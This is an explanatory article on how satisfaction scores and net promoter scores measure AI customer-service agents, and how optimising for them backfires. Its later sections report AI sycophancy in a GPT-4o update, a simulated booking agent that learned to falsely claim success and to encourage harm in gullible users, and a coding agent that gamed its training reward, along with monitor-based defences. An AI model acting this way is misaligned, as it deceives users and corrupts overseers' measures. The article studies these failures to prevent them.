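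The airline can also measure the agreement bonus directly. Suppose it randomly assigns half of its 10,000 monthly conversations to its current agent and half to a version with the same tools and rules but instructions to avoid unearned agreement. If 10% of users answer, each version gets about 500 ratings. With a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.2 points. The airline would then check the bookings and compare ratings separately for successes and failures, so that it doesn't mistake higher ratings from completing more tasks for an effect of the agent's manner.

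A bonus would do the most damage among failures, but there are fewer of them. If the agent succeeds for 82% of the people who answer, each group of 500 contains only about 90 failures. Among those, the airline could reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more, so it might need to run the test for several months. It should also compare the groups' response rates, because a customer the agent has just corrected may be more likely to answer the survey, or to close the chat without answering it.

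## What net promoter scores and satisfaction averages predict

A company can accept that many individual ratings are wrong and still trust the average. If the errors stay about the same from month to month, a higher average should mean better service, and perhaps more sales. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on the net promoter score (NPS), which many large companies use. In 2018, 50 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned it more than 150 times on calls with investors, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by MeasuringU, a user experience research firm.

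### The argument for one number

Fred Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, introduced the net promoter score in 2003 in a Harvard Business Review article called "The One Number You Need to Grow". Customers rate how likely they are to recommend the company from 0 to 10, and are classed as "promoters" (9 or 10), "passives" (7 or 8) or "detractors" (0 to 6). The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors.

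Bain & Company's *One number to grow* (2005) argues that a company with more promoters and fewer detractors should grow faster. By its reasoning, customers risk their own reputation when they recommend a company, so they do it only if they are very loyal, and their recommendations may bring in new customers. The paper considers repeat purchases a poor sign of loyalty, because a traveler may keep using an airline only because it has the most flights to her city, while an older driver may rarely buy a car but still recommend the brand to a niece.

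Bain also liked the speed of a short survey. Enterprise, a car rental company, asked customers two questions each month and could rank its 5,000 US branches within days. One question was about the quality of the rental and the other was about renting again, but neither was about recommending Enterprise. A branch got credit only for customers who gave the top rating.

Bain and the software company Satmetrix tracked 400 companies in more than a dozen industries and found that, in most industries, companies with more enthusiastic customers had grown faster. Reichheld later wrote in *The Microeconomics of Customer Relationships* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that a 12-point rise in net promoter score corresponded, on average, to a doubling of a company's growth rate, though this varied a lot between industries.

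Reichheld's 2003 evidence compared scores from 2001 and 2002 with sales growth from 1999 to 2002, so much of the growth had happened before the customers answered. The comparison could show that growing companies had enthusiastic customers, but not that the score predicted growth.

### What the formula throws away

Suppose an airline tests two versions of its AI agent and gets 1,000 answers to the recommendation question for each.

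| Answer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 200 |
| 8 | 0 | 800 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Net promoter score | 20 | 20 |
| Average answer | 6.0 | 8.2 |

Version A has 400 furious customers and Version B has none, but both have an NPS of 20. If the airline fixed Version A's worst failures, so that those 400 customers answered 6 instead of 0, the average would rise from 6.0 to 8.4 and the NPS would still be 20. If 100 of Version B's customers answered 9 instead of 8, the average would rise by only 0.1 but the NPS would rise to 30.

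Subtracting one percentage from another usually increases the sampling error too. If P is the share of promoters, D the share of detractors and n the number of answers, then:

margin of error = 1.96 × √((P + D − (P − D)²) / n)

With 50% promoters, 30% detractors and 1,000 answers, the NPS is 20 with a margin of error of 5.4 points. The share of promoters has a margin of 3.1 points, and the company would need about 3,000 answers to measure the NPS that precisely. The difference between two such months has a margin of about 7.6 points, so a rise from 20 to 27 could be chance. At the response rates of 2–8% that Fin reports for satisfaction surveys, 1,000 answers would take 12,500 to 50,000 conversations.

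MeasuringU, which is sympathetic to the net promoter score, accepts that the score needs larger samples but argues that the loss of detail may be worth it. Counting only the most enthusiastic customers seems to predict business results about as well as averaging everyone's answers. Among 46 Dutch companies, the share of customers giving the top satisfaction rating correlated with sales growth at 0.49, compared with 0.48 for an index of five satisfaction questions.

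### Does the score predict sales?

*The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics* (Morgan and Rego, 2006) was an early independent test of Reichheld's claim. It compared six measures of customer opinion with later business performance, using data on 80 companies from 1994 to 2000. Average satisfaction was the best predictor. It was statistically significant for all six kinds of performance and explained between 5% and 16% of the variation in each. The paper's version of "net promoters" was not a statistically significant predictor of any of them.

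But the survey data didn't include Reichheld's question, so Morgan and Rego took the percentage of customers who had discussed their experiences with anyone and subtracted the percentage who had complained. Under that rule, a passenger who told her friends about a terrible flight but never complained to the airline would have counted in its favor. Keiningham, Aksoy and colleagues (2008), in *Net Promoter, Recommendations, and Business Performance*, objected that this wasn't a test of the NPS. Morgan and Rego (2008) showed in their reply, *Can Behavioral WOM Measures Provide Insight into the Net Promoter Concept*, that their measure and the real one were closely correlated. That helps their case but doesn't settle it, because two closely correlated measures can still differ in how well they predict something else.

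Keiningham was a critic of the score. In 2007, he and colleagues tested it on 17 Norwegian companies and found that it was the best or second-best predictor of growth in only two of five industries. But each industry had only three to five companies, so even large differences between the measures could have been due to chance. Satisfaction didn't predict growth significantly either, so the study is weak evidence against the NPS in particular.

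MeasuringU's review of about 20 academic papers includes several with larger samples. In three of them, the NPS and satisfaction did almost equally well.

| What researchers tried to predict | Correlation with NPS | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth of 46 Dutch companies | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Whether customers of 93 Dutch companies stayed for two years | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Changes in how 1,138 US customers divided their spending | 0.07 | 0.07 |

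The first row compares companies, while the other two follow individual customers, whose behavior the scores barely predicted. This partly supports the claim that averages can be useful even when individual answers are not, although the rows also measure different outcomes. In the two-year study, how long someone had already been a customer predicted retention slightly better than either score did.

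The link between satisfaction and business results is usually weaker than in the first row. Across 251 correlations from 96 studies published between 1991 and 2017, the average was 0.10, so satisfaction accounted for about 1% of the variation in performance.

Among seven big sportswear brands in the United States, an improving NPS predicted faster sales growth, but a high NPS didn't. Between 2013 and 2017, 38,644 people aged 16 to 30 rated the brands, including some they hadn't bought. For each additional point of improvement in a brand's score, its sales growth in the next quarter was about 1.5 percentage points higher. The result was somewhat fragile, since it disappeared when sales were measured two or three quarters later instead of one. Adding the score to a model that already included prices, past growth and the state of the market raised the share of variation it explained from 32%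 to only 35%. A question about whether people would consider buying the brand did equally well.

An improvement in net promoter score predicted sales only when the score included people who weren't customers. Among current customers, the group most companies survey, changes in the score had no significant relationship with later growth.

The most favorable result for the score comes from a British furniture chain with 96 stores, where a one-point rise in NPS across all stores corresponded to about 0.5% more annual revenue. Two more recent papers are also divided. *Taking the measure of net promoter score* finds that, in most product categories, the score matches the word of mouth people report. Lacohee, Souchon and colleagues note continuing doubts about whether the score's method is sound in *The Net Promoter Score interrogated through a services marketing lens*.

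MeasuringU concludes that research has "qualified" the score rather than discredited it, which seems fair. The score predicts sales about as well as satisfaction does, though it isn't the one number a company needs. MeasuringU also points out that some critics worked for competitors of Satmetrix, Keiningham at Ipsos Loyalty and another at JD Power. Bain, Satmetrix and Reichheld also had an interest, as joint owners of the trademark.

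### A score for the brand, not the task

Even if a net promoter score predicted sales perfectly, it might be a poor measure of whether an AI agent did what a customer asked. A passenger's willingness to recommend an airline depends on its fares, routes, seats and delays, and perhaps on whether her friends ever fly. She may give a 9 because the flight was cheap, even though the agent failed to change it, or a 3 because the airline sent her suitcase to the wrong country, even though the agent changed the flight correctly.

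Many surveys don't ask about a recent task. For its 2025 rankings, the research company Forrester asked more than 275,000 customers about brands they had dealt with in the past 12 months. Such a survey can include many people who have never used the company's agent. In the sportswear results, the version of the score that predicted sales even included people who had bought nothing from the brand.

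Suppose 5% of an airline's customers used its agent in the past year. The NPS is 40 among those whose task succeeded and −20 among those whose task failed. A bad update then cuts the agent's success rate from 80% to 60%.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| NPS among people who used the agent | 28 | 16 |
| Change in the airline's overall NPS | n/a | −0.6 |

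The agent now fails twice as often, but the airline's overall score has dropped by less than a point. To measure that drop with a margin of error of 0.6 points, the airline would need about 160,000 answers before the update and the same number after it. Even then, a small fare cut could raise the score enough to hide the drop.

If the airline surveyed only people who used the agent, it could detect the 12-point drop with about 1,000 answers from each period. That is probably why recommendation scores rose with better versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. But the airline couldn't work out the agent's success rate from a score of 16, because a reliable agent at an airline people dislike could get the same score.

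### Satisfied patients

Medicine is a harder test than sales, because researchers can compare patients' opinions with what happened to their health. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Patients rated their care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The researchers compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, after adjusting for health, income, insurance and earlier use of care.

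| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter, compared with least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency visit the next year | 8% lower (borderline significant) |
| Odds of a hospital admission the next year | 12% higher |
| Total health spending the next year | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs the next year | 9.1% higher |
| Risk of death, over an average of 3.9 years | 26% higher |

The last figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5% to 53%, and covers only the 36,428 people with death records. Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do them little good and sometimes cause harm. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and the increase in the risk of death grew to 44% when the researchers left out the sickest people. Both findings count against the alternative explanation that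 very sick people see more of their doctors, come to rely on them, and rate them highly.

Critics had good reasons to doubt that satisfying care caused the deaths. Hays, a researcher at UCLA, argues that medical care could have prevented only 21% of them. More than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey, and more than half of the patients who had reported the best experiences reported worse ones a year later.

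The original team repeated the analysis with more people and a shorter follow-up. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) followed 92,952 people for two years each, and 907 died. When they adjusted only for characteristics such as age, sex and income, satisfaction had no relationship with death. When they also adjusted for how healthy people felt, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying. Feeling healthy goes with both higher satisfaction and a lower risk of death, which would explain why the link appeared only after the second adjustment.

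The link also appeared only in women. Unnecessary treatment should harm men too, so Jerant and colleagues suspect that something about the more satisfied women explains the link. The two studies are therefore poor evidence that pleasing patients is dangerous, but they do show that patients' ratings can be high without better health outcomes.

Sicker patients may choose or rate their doctors differently. A Norwegian study, *Does Your Doctor Matter?* (Ginja, Riise and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem. When a family doctor in Norway retires or moves away, a computer assigns the patients to new local doctors at random. The study used these reassignments to estimate how much each doctor affected the survival of patients aged 55 or older. Moving from a doctor in the bottom quarter to one in the top quarter added about 3.5 months to a patient's predicted life expectancy.

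Patients' ratings of doctors on a Norwegian website were unrelated to how much the doctors extended their patients' lives. Patients who chose to switch doctors didn't tend to move to better ones either, even though people in the study saw their doctor 7.5 times a year on average. They moved to doctors who were popular, experienced, female or specialized. Each doctor's rating already combined several patients' opinions, so this is direct evidence against the idea that averaging solves the problem. The evidence is limited because people who post ratings online may be unusual, and a doctor can be good at relieving pain or treating depression without making patients live longer.

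Other research is more favorable to patients' opinions. Doyle and colleagues concluded in a review more than a decade ago that patients had better experiences where care was safer and more effective. King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) examined the link with safety again in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, using 30 studies, nearly all of hospital care.

| Result | Studies |
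|---|---|
| Better experience consistently went with better safety | 7 |
| Mixed results | 17 |
| No relationship | 6 |

None of the 30 studies found that worse patient experiences went with better safety. But King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and 12 of the studies measured whether people, mostly hospital staff, thought the hospital had a good safety culture. Patients and nurses may both notice when a ward is short of staff, so their opinions can agree even if neither group knows how many patients were harmed.

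Much of the disagreement between these studies could arise because patients can judge only some parts of their care. A patient knows whether a nurse explained her new medicine, and a clear explanation may prevent a mistake. But she usually can't tell whether her doctor should have ordered a cancer test two years earlier. Similarly, an airline customer usually can't tell when an agent explains the refund rules pleasantly but gets them wrong.

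### Popular teachers

Universities have used student ratings to judge teachers for decades. When many teachers each teach a group of students in the same large course and all the students sit the same exam, researchers can test the ratings by comparing each teacher's average rating with the group's average exam result. An influential 1981 analysis found a correlation of 0.43 between the two, which suggested that students could recognize good teaching fairly well.

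Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, showed that this result came largely from small studies, which are more likely to produce high correlations by chance and to get published when they do. After allowing for this and adding newer research, they found no significant relationship between ratings and learning.

A common exam may also reward teachers who prepare students narrowly for it. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, could track how students did in later courses because the US Air Force Academy assigns students to professors at random and requires them to take more advanced courses afterward. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in the follow-on courses than students of less popular professors.

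The students' ratings reflected how well they were doing at the time, but the students couldn't yet know how well the course had prepared them for the next one.

### Klarna's assistant

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna made the best-known satisfaction claim about a deployed AI agent. It said its new assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. It also said the assistant matched human staff on customer satisfaction, cut the time to resolve an inquiry from 11 minutes to under two, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%.

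In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had lowered quality by giving too much weight to cost. Klarna began recruiting human support staff again so that customers could always reach a person, but kept its AI assistant.

The two statements could both be true, because equal average ratings can hide a difference in quality if the assistant and human staff handle different problems. The next table illustrates this with invented ratings out of 5. In this example, nine-tenths of the assistant's conversations are simple, compared with a third of those handled by staff.

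| | Simple problems | Hard problems | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Human staff | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Human staff could do better than an AI agent on both easy and hard problems and still get the same average rating, because they handle most of the hard ones. Klarna didn't break down the ratings in its announcement by type of problem or report how many customers had answered, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, didn't publish any measurements of quality either, and his remark about quality doesn't show that the satisfaction figure was wrong.

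The fall in repeat inquiries was better evidence that the assistant solved problems, although some customers may have given up or found help elsewhere.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is a field study of customer service that measured both satisfaction and resolution, although the AI helped human staff instead of replacing them. The study covered more than 5,000 support workers, some of whom got a tool that suggested replies. The tool increased issues resolved per hour by about 15% and the share of issues resolved by a little over one percentage point, but the net promoter score didn't change significantly. In the invented airline, where a success was worth 60 points more than a failure, one extra percentage point of successes would raise the score among people who used the agent by only 0.6 points. A company should therefore expect a flat score from an improvement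 that small, even if every customer whose problem was solved noticed and was grateful.

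## What happens when the score becomes a target

An informative satisfaction score can lose much of its meaning once someone's pay, a product launch or a model's training depends on it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. It happens because there are often easier ways to raise the score than completing more tasks.

In the invented month, 850 of 1,000 respondents said yes. If, as before, 95% of users say yes after a success and 40% after a failure, the agent succeeded for about 82% of respondents. The airline now offers its support manager a bonus if the share of yes answers reaches 90%. The table shows four ways to reach that share.

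| What changes | How much it has to change | Success rate among the 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completes more tasks | About 91 more successes | 91% |
| Some unhappy customers get no survey | 56 of the 150 who would say no | 82% |
| Some unhappy customers answer differently | 50 of the 150 who would say no | 82% |
| The agent makes failures sound more like successes | Users say yes after 68% of failures | 82% |

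Unless the agent completes more tasks, 182 customers still have a failed task when the manager collects her bonus.

### Changing who is asked

Employees whose pay depends on a survey can keep it away from unhappy customers. On Harvard Business Review's blog network, Rob Markey, a consultant at Bain, describes a rumor that some Enterprise car rental branches changed a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers so that the survey callers couldn't reach them. Enterprise treats this as grounds for dismissal. Markey also watched a shop clerk circle the survey invitation on some customers' receipts and say she would get an award if they mentioned her by name. In WardsAuto's *Dealers Unhappy With Satisfaction Surveys*, a Nevada car dealer says that dealerships sometimes give the carmaker a wrong address for a buyer they know is unhappy, though he says his own doesn't.

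A rumor, a shopping trip and an accusation against competitors are not enough to show how common this is. But even Reichheld, who invented the net promoter score, came to see manipulation as a serious problem. *Net Promoter 3.0*, which he co-wrote for Harvard Business Review, criticizes companies that never survey customers whose claims they have denied. This is company policy rather than the act of one employee. A company using an AI agent can do much the same through its survey settings, or just by keeping Copilot Studio's default ending.

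### Changing how people answer

A company can survey everyone and still get misleading answers if its staff plead for good ones. According to Edmunds, car dealerships commonly have satisfaction targets of 95% or higher, and a salesperson who misses the target will probably lose a bonus that can exceed a third of their earnings. A writer for the market research magazine Quirk's describes buying a Ford from a salesman who said he would lose his bonus if he got anything less than a perfect score, even if the reason was dirty bathrooms. The salesman also offered to fix any problem before the survey arrived. Such a fix helps the customer, but the score no longer shows that there was a problem. Gallup warned that the scores might simply reflect the pressure dealers put on customers.

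Sometimes the people answering also benefit from a high score. In the UK's National Student Survey, undergraduates rate their courses, and the results feed into league tables. Times Higher Education's *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options* reports that a lecturer at Kingston University told students to give a five instead of a four because everybody else was doing it. The lecturer also warned that employers wouldn't want graduates of a bottom-ranked university. In Kingston University's *Statement in response to National Student Survey complaint* (2008), the vice-chancellor expressed regret and called it an isolated incident.

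The funding council that ran the survey in England investigated 30 claims over seven years that staff had tried to inflate ratings, according to Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims 'raise questions' about data reliability* (2016). In some cases, staff had allegedly filled in responses themselves. Thirty is a small number for a national survey, but students who willingly inflate their ratings have little reason to report it.

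Ratings can also rise without anyone asking. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them out of five. The share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better freelancers could explain this, so the researchers compared the public ratings with two other signs of what employers thought.

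For ten months, the marketplace also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. The average private rating fell during this period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public.

Filippas and colleagues also trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text. They applied it to later reviews and found that the text had become somewhat more positive, but the stars had risen much more. They estimate that over half of the six-year increase came from lower standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

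The marketplace then began showing future employers each freelancer's average private rating, calculated over batches so that freelancers generally couldn't tell who gave which score. Private ratings started rising immediately, though the written reviews changed little. Since freelancers couldn't easily retaliate against an anonymous employer, the most likely reason is that employers didn't want to hurt someone's chances of finding work. Each increase also adds to this reluctance, because four stars does more damage when nearly everyone else has five. In a 2019 draft, Filippas and colleagues projected that, at the pace so far, the average private rating would reach the maximum about seven years after the change.

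Customers probably feel less sympathy for an AI agent than for a freelancer. Filippas and colleagues suggest that ratings stay more spread out when the setting is less personal, as with products on Amazon. But a customer may still be lenient if the survey also covers the employee who took over from the agent. A company could also program its agent to plead for top marks, as the car salesman did.

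### Charging for each resolution

Vendors that charge per resolution have a financial incentive to increase the number of resolutions. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* quotes analyst Craig Durr, who gives prices of $0.99 at Intercom (now Fin), $0.50 at HubSpot, and $1.50 to $2.00 at Zendesk. Durr points out that these prices aren't comparable because each vendor defines a resolution differently.

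Suppose 100 customers bring the airline's agent problems that are usually too hard for it. If the agent hands them all to human staff immediately, the vendor earns nothing. If it tries to help, it solves 20 of the problems. Another 40 customers demand a human, and the vendor doesn't charge for them. The remaining 40 leave without saying anything, but 10 of them return to the chat, and the vendor reverses the charges for those 10. The vendor therefore bills for 50 resolutions, the 20 solved problems and the 30 customers who left and didn't return. At $0.99 each, that comes to $49.50, of which $29.70 is for problems the agent failed to solve.

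Siena, which sells a competing agent, argues that charging by result encourages vendors to let their agents handle problems they aren't equipped for. Siena charges a flat rate per conversation instead, which removes the reason to exaggerate success but pays the vendor just as much for a failure. If a customer has to come back with the same problem, Siena could be paid twice. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive defends charging by outcome, arguing that customers get value from solved problems rather than from activity. That is a good argument if the contract provides a way to distinguish solved problems from abandoned ones.

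Some contract terms limit the problem. Fin reverses the charge even if the customer returns in a later billing period. Under Intercom's terms for phone calls, the company using Fin pays nothing when a caller asks for a person or when a call is abandoned during the transfer. Fin also charges for a "procedure handoff", in which the agent completes a set of steps and then passes the customer to staff as the company intended. Durr mentions agents that verify a customer and find her order before handing over, and says the industry hasn't settled how to price this work. Paying for these handoffs gives the vendor less reason to hold on to a customer who needs a human.

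Durr advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing, including how it treats silence, and to work out what they would pay for four real cases:

- One that the agent handles fully
- One that it hands over immediately
- One that it hands over after diagnosing the problem
- One that it completes after a human approves

A buyer could also ask the vendor to reverse the charge when a customer phones or emails about the same problem. The strongest protection would be an audit clause. If a check of randomly chosen billed resolutions found that 30% had failed, the vendor would refund 30% of the month's bill. The vendor would then gain nothing, on average, from counting failures as successes.

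### The GPT-4o update

In the examples so far, people manipulated the survey while the service stayed the same. But a company can also train an AI agent or chatbot on users' approval, and training it to score higher changes how it behaves.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI started a full rollback four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users' approval had influenced both the update's training and the decision to launch it.

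OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users, and adjusting the model to write more high-scoring answers. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

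Before launch, OpenAI gave the new version of ChatGPT to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs ratings, which answers they preferred and how they used it. They seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees cited in a New York Times investigation (reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no prelaunch test for sycophancy and launched it because users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

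Using approval only in training or only in launch tests can still cause trouble. A model trained without thumbs ratings could win over test users with flattery, and a separate test for sycophancy could have stopped OpenAI's model before launch. Using approval for both is riskier because the launch test then partly repeats the training. If OpenAI trains a model to get more thumbs up and test users give it more, the training has worked, but the answers may be no better.

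OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Researchers disagree about how much preference training causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found sycophancy in models before preference training, although that result didn't hold for OpenAI's base models.

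### A booking agent that learned to lie

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation how training on approval could go wrong, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to write more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

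In one of the simulations, users wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

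Another simulation involved people seeking emotional support. In this group, 2% would reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug use, and their backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average rating, or a check of a few dozen random conversations, could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

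Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using a language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data often helped. This filtering stopped the trained model from learning to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

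The setup made deception unusually attractive. The booking tool never worked, so the model couldn't earn a good rating by making the booking, and the simulated users had no way to check whether it had been made. The models were also small by today's standards, though the results were similar with a 27-billion-parameter model. The experiments are good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted deception, but they can't show how often it would happen with real customers and a tool that usually works.

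### Training on real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested a similar reward on real people, using the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a message. Users add one to only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers trained a scoring model to predict how likely a message was to get one. They first used it to compare ten versions of the chatbot that they hadn't trained directly to earn hearts. Across these versions, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users sent hearts.

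Han and colleagues then included the predicted hearts in the training reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions from real users | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | Slightly lower |
| 0.3 | +28% | Clearly lower |

Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The model's tone became bubblier, and with too much weight on hearts, it began ending messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often sent a heart when closing a conversation, which probably explains why goodbyes were so effective at earning them. Hearts had been a reasonable sign of satisfaction, and new users who gave more of them were somewhat more likely to stay. But an affectionate goodbye doesn't make a conversation more useful. The researchers recommend the lower weight as a compromise.

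Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its coding agent, Composer, on what users do after it responds, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways Composer gamed the reward. In one, Cursor had been discarding any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures.

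Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the agent was editing less.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to get away with when real people are using the agent. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a programmer trying to finish her work will object. Their argument is plausible for code, which programmers can run, and their test with users gave encouraging results. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The argument is less plausible for the airline's customer, who may not discover the lie about her booking until she reaches the airport, long after her rating has entered the training data.

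### Changing what the training rewards

Delaying the rating until the user knows what happened can reduce the problem. *RLHS* (2025) does this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the AI's advice before they rate it. In three simulated consulting tasks and experiments with people, models trained this way were significantly more useful than models trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. However, the method depends on an accurate simulation, and *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple one may miss complicated consequences.

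*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves mathematically that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. It also derives a version of the training that stays as close as possible to the usual result without letting sycophancy rise above its original level. This version can still leave the model as sycophantic as it was before training.

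Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add a monitor to the agent's training. The agent still earns a reward for how good the outcome looks, but the monitor, a second model, reads the complete record of its actions and tries to expose deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation against the record, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier upholds. The monitor also keeps learning, so the agent can't just find a trick that a fixed monitor would miss.

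The penalty for lying has to outweigh the benefit. Suppose a false claim of success earns an agent 0.3 points more than admitting failure, and the monitor exposes 60% of such claims. If only exposed lies are penalized, the penalty must be more than 0.5 points, because with a smaller one the agent would still score higher on average by lying.

Li and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. It beat the best alternative by 39.8% on tasks completed without deception on a simulated shopping site, and by 15.3% on questions that required searching for information. It still helped when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. But they used small models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their guarantee of honesty holds only if the verifier makes limited errors. Elsewhere, LLM judges that read full records have missed many failures, so a company would need to test the verifier before relying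 on it.

### What users caught, and what to keep separate

Even after the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI still calls the thumbs signal "often useful", since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Users also helped expose the fault. In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, varunprajan quotes the New York Times investigation as saying that the test users had liked the new version but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* thanks the people who spoke up.

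The users who made those complaints had recognized the flattery and explained what was wrong, which they couldn't do with a thumbs rating. A thumbs-based average also includes ratings from users who enjoyed the flattery. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day. A company can therefore learn about a fault from complaints, but it can't learn from them what most users think or whether an agent completed its tasks.

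OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when user tests look good. It says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it has also changed how it uses feedback and is working on measuring long-term usefulness. In England, the universities' funding council warned that a university that tried to sway students' answers could have to pay for a new survey, according to Times Higher Education's *Linking NSS scores to job prospects is 'inappropriate influence', says Hefce* (2016).

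A company can also keep at least one measure out of training, pay and vendors' bills. For an airline, the best one is probably a check of the bookings themselves. Reichheld and his co-authors similarly propose checking survey scores against audited revenue from all customers, which staff can't raise by pleading with customers. If the company uses a survey for this purpose, it should draw the sample automatically, so that nobody whose bonus depends on the result can choose whom to ask.

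Even a measure kept out of training becomes a target if the company uses it to choose between many versions. Suppose the airline tries 20 versions of its agent that are equally good, and collects 500 satisfaction ratings for each, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The highest average will typically be about 0.1 points too high through luck alone. If the versions differ in how much they flatter customers, choosing the highest score will also tend to favor one that flatters more. The airline could use the ratings to narrow the 20 versions to two or three, then check the bookings of a new random sample of customers before deciding which to launch.
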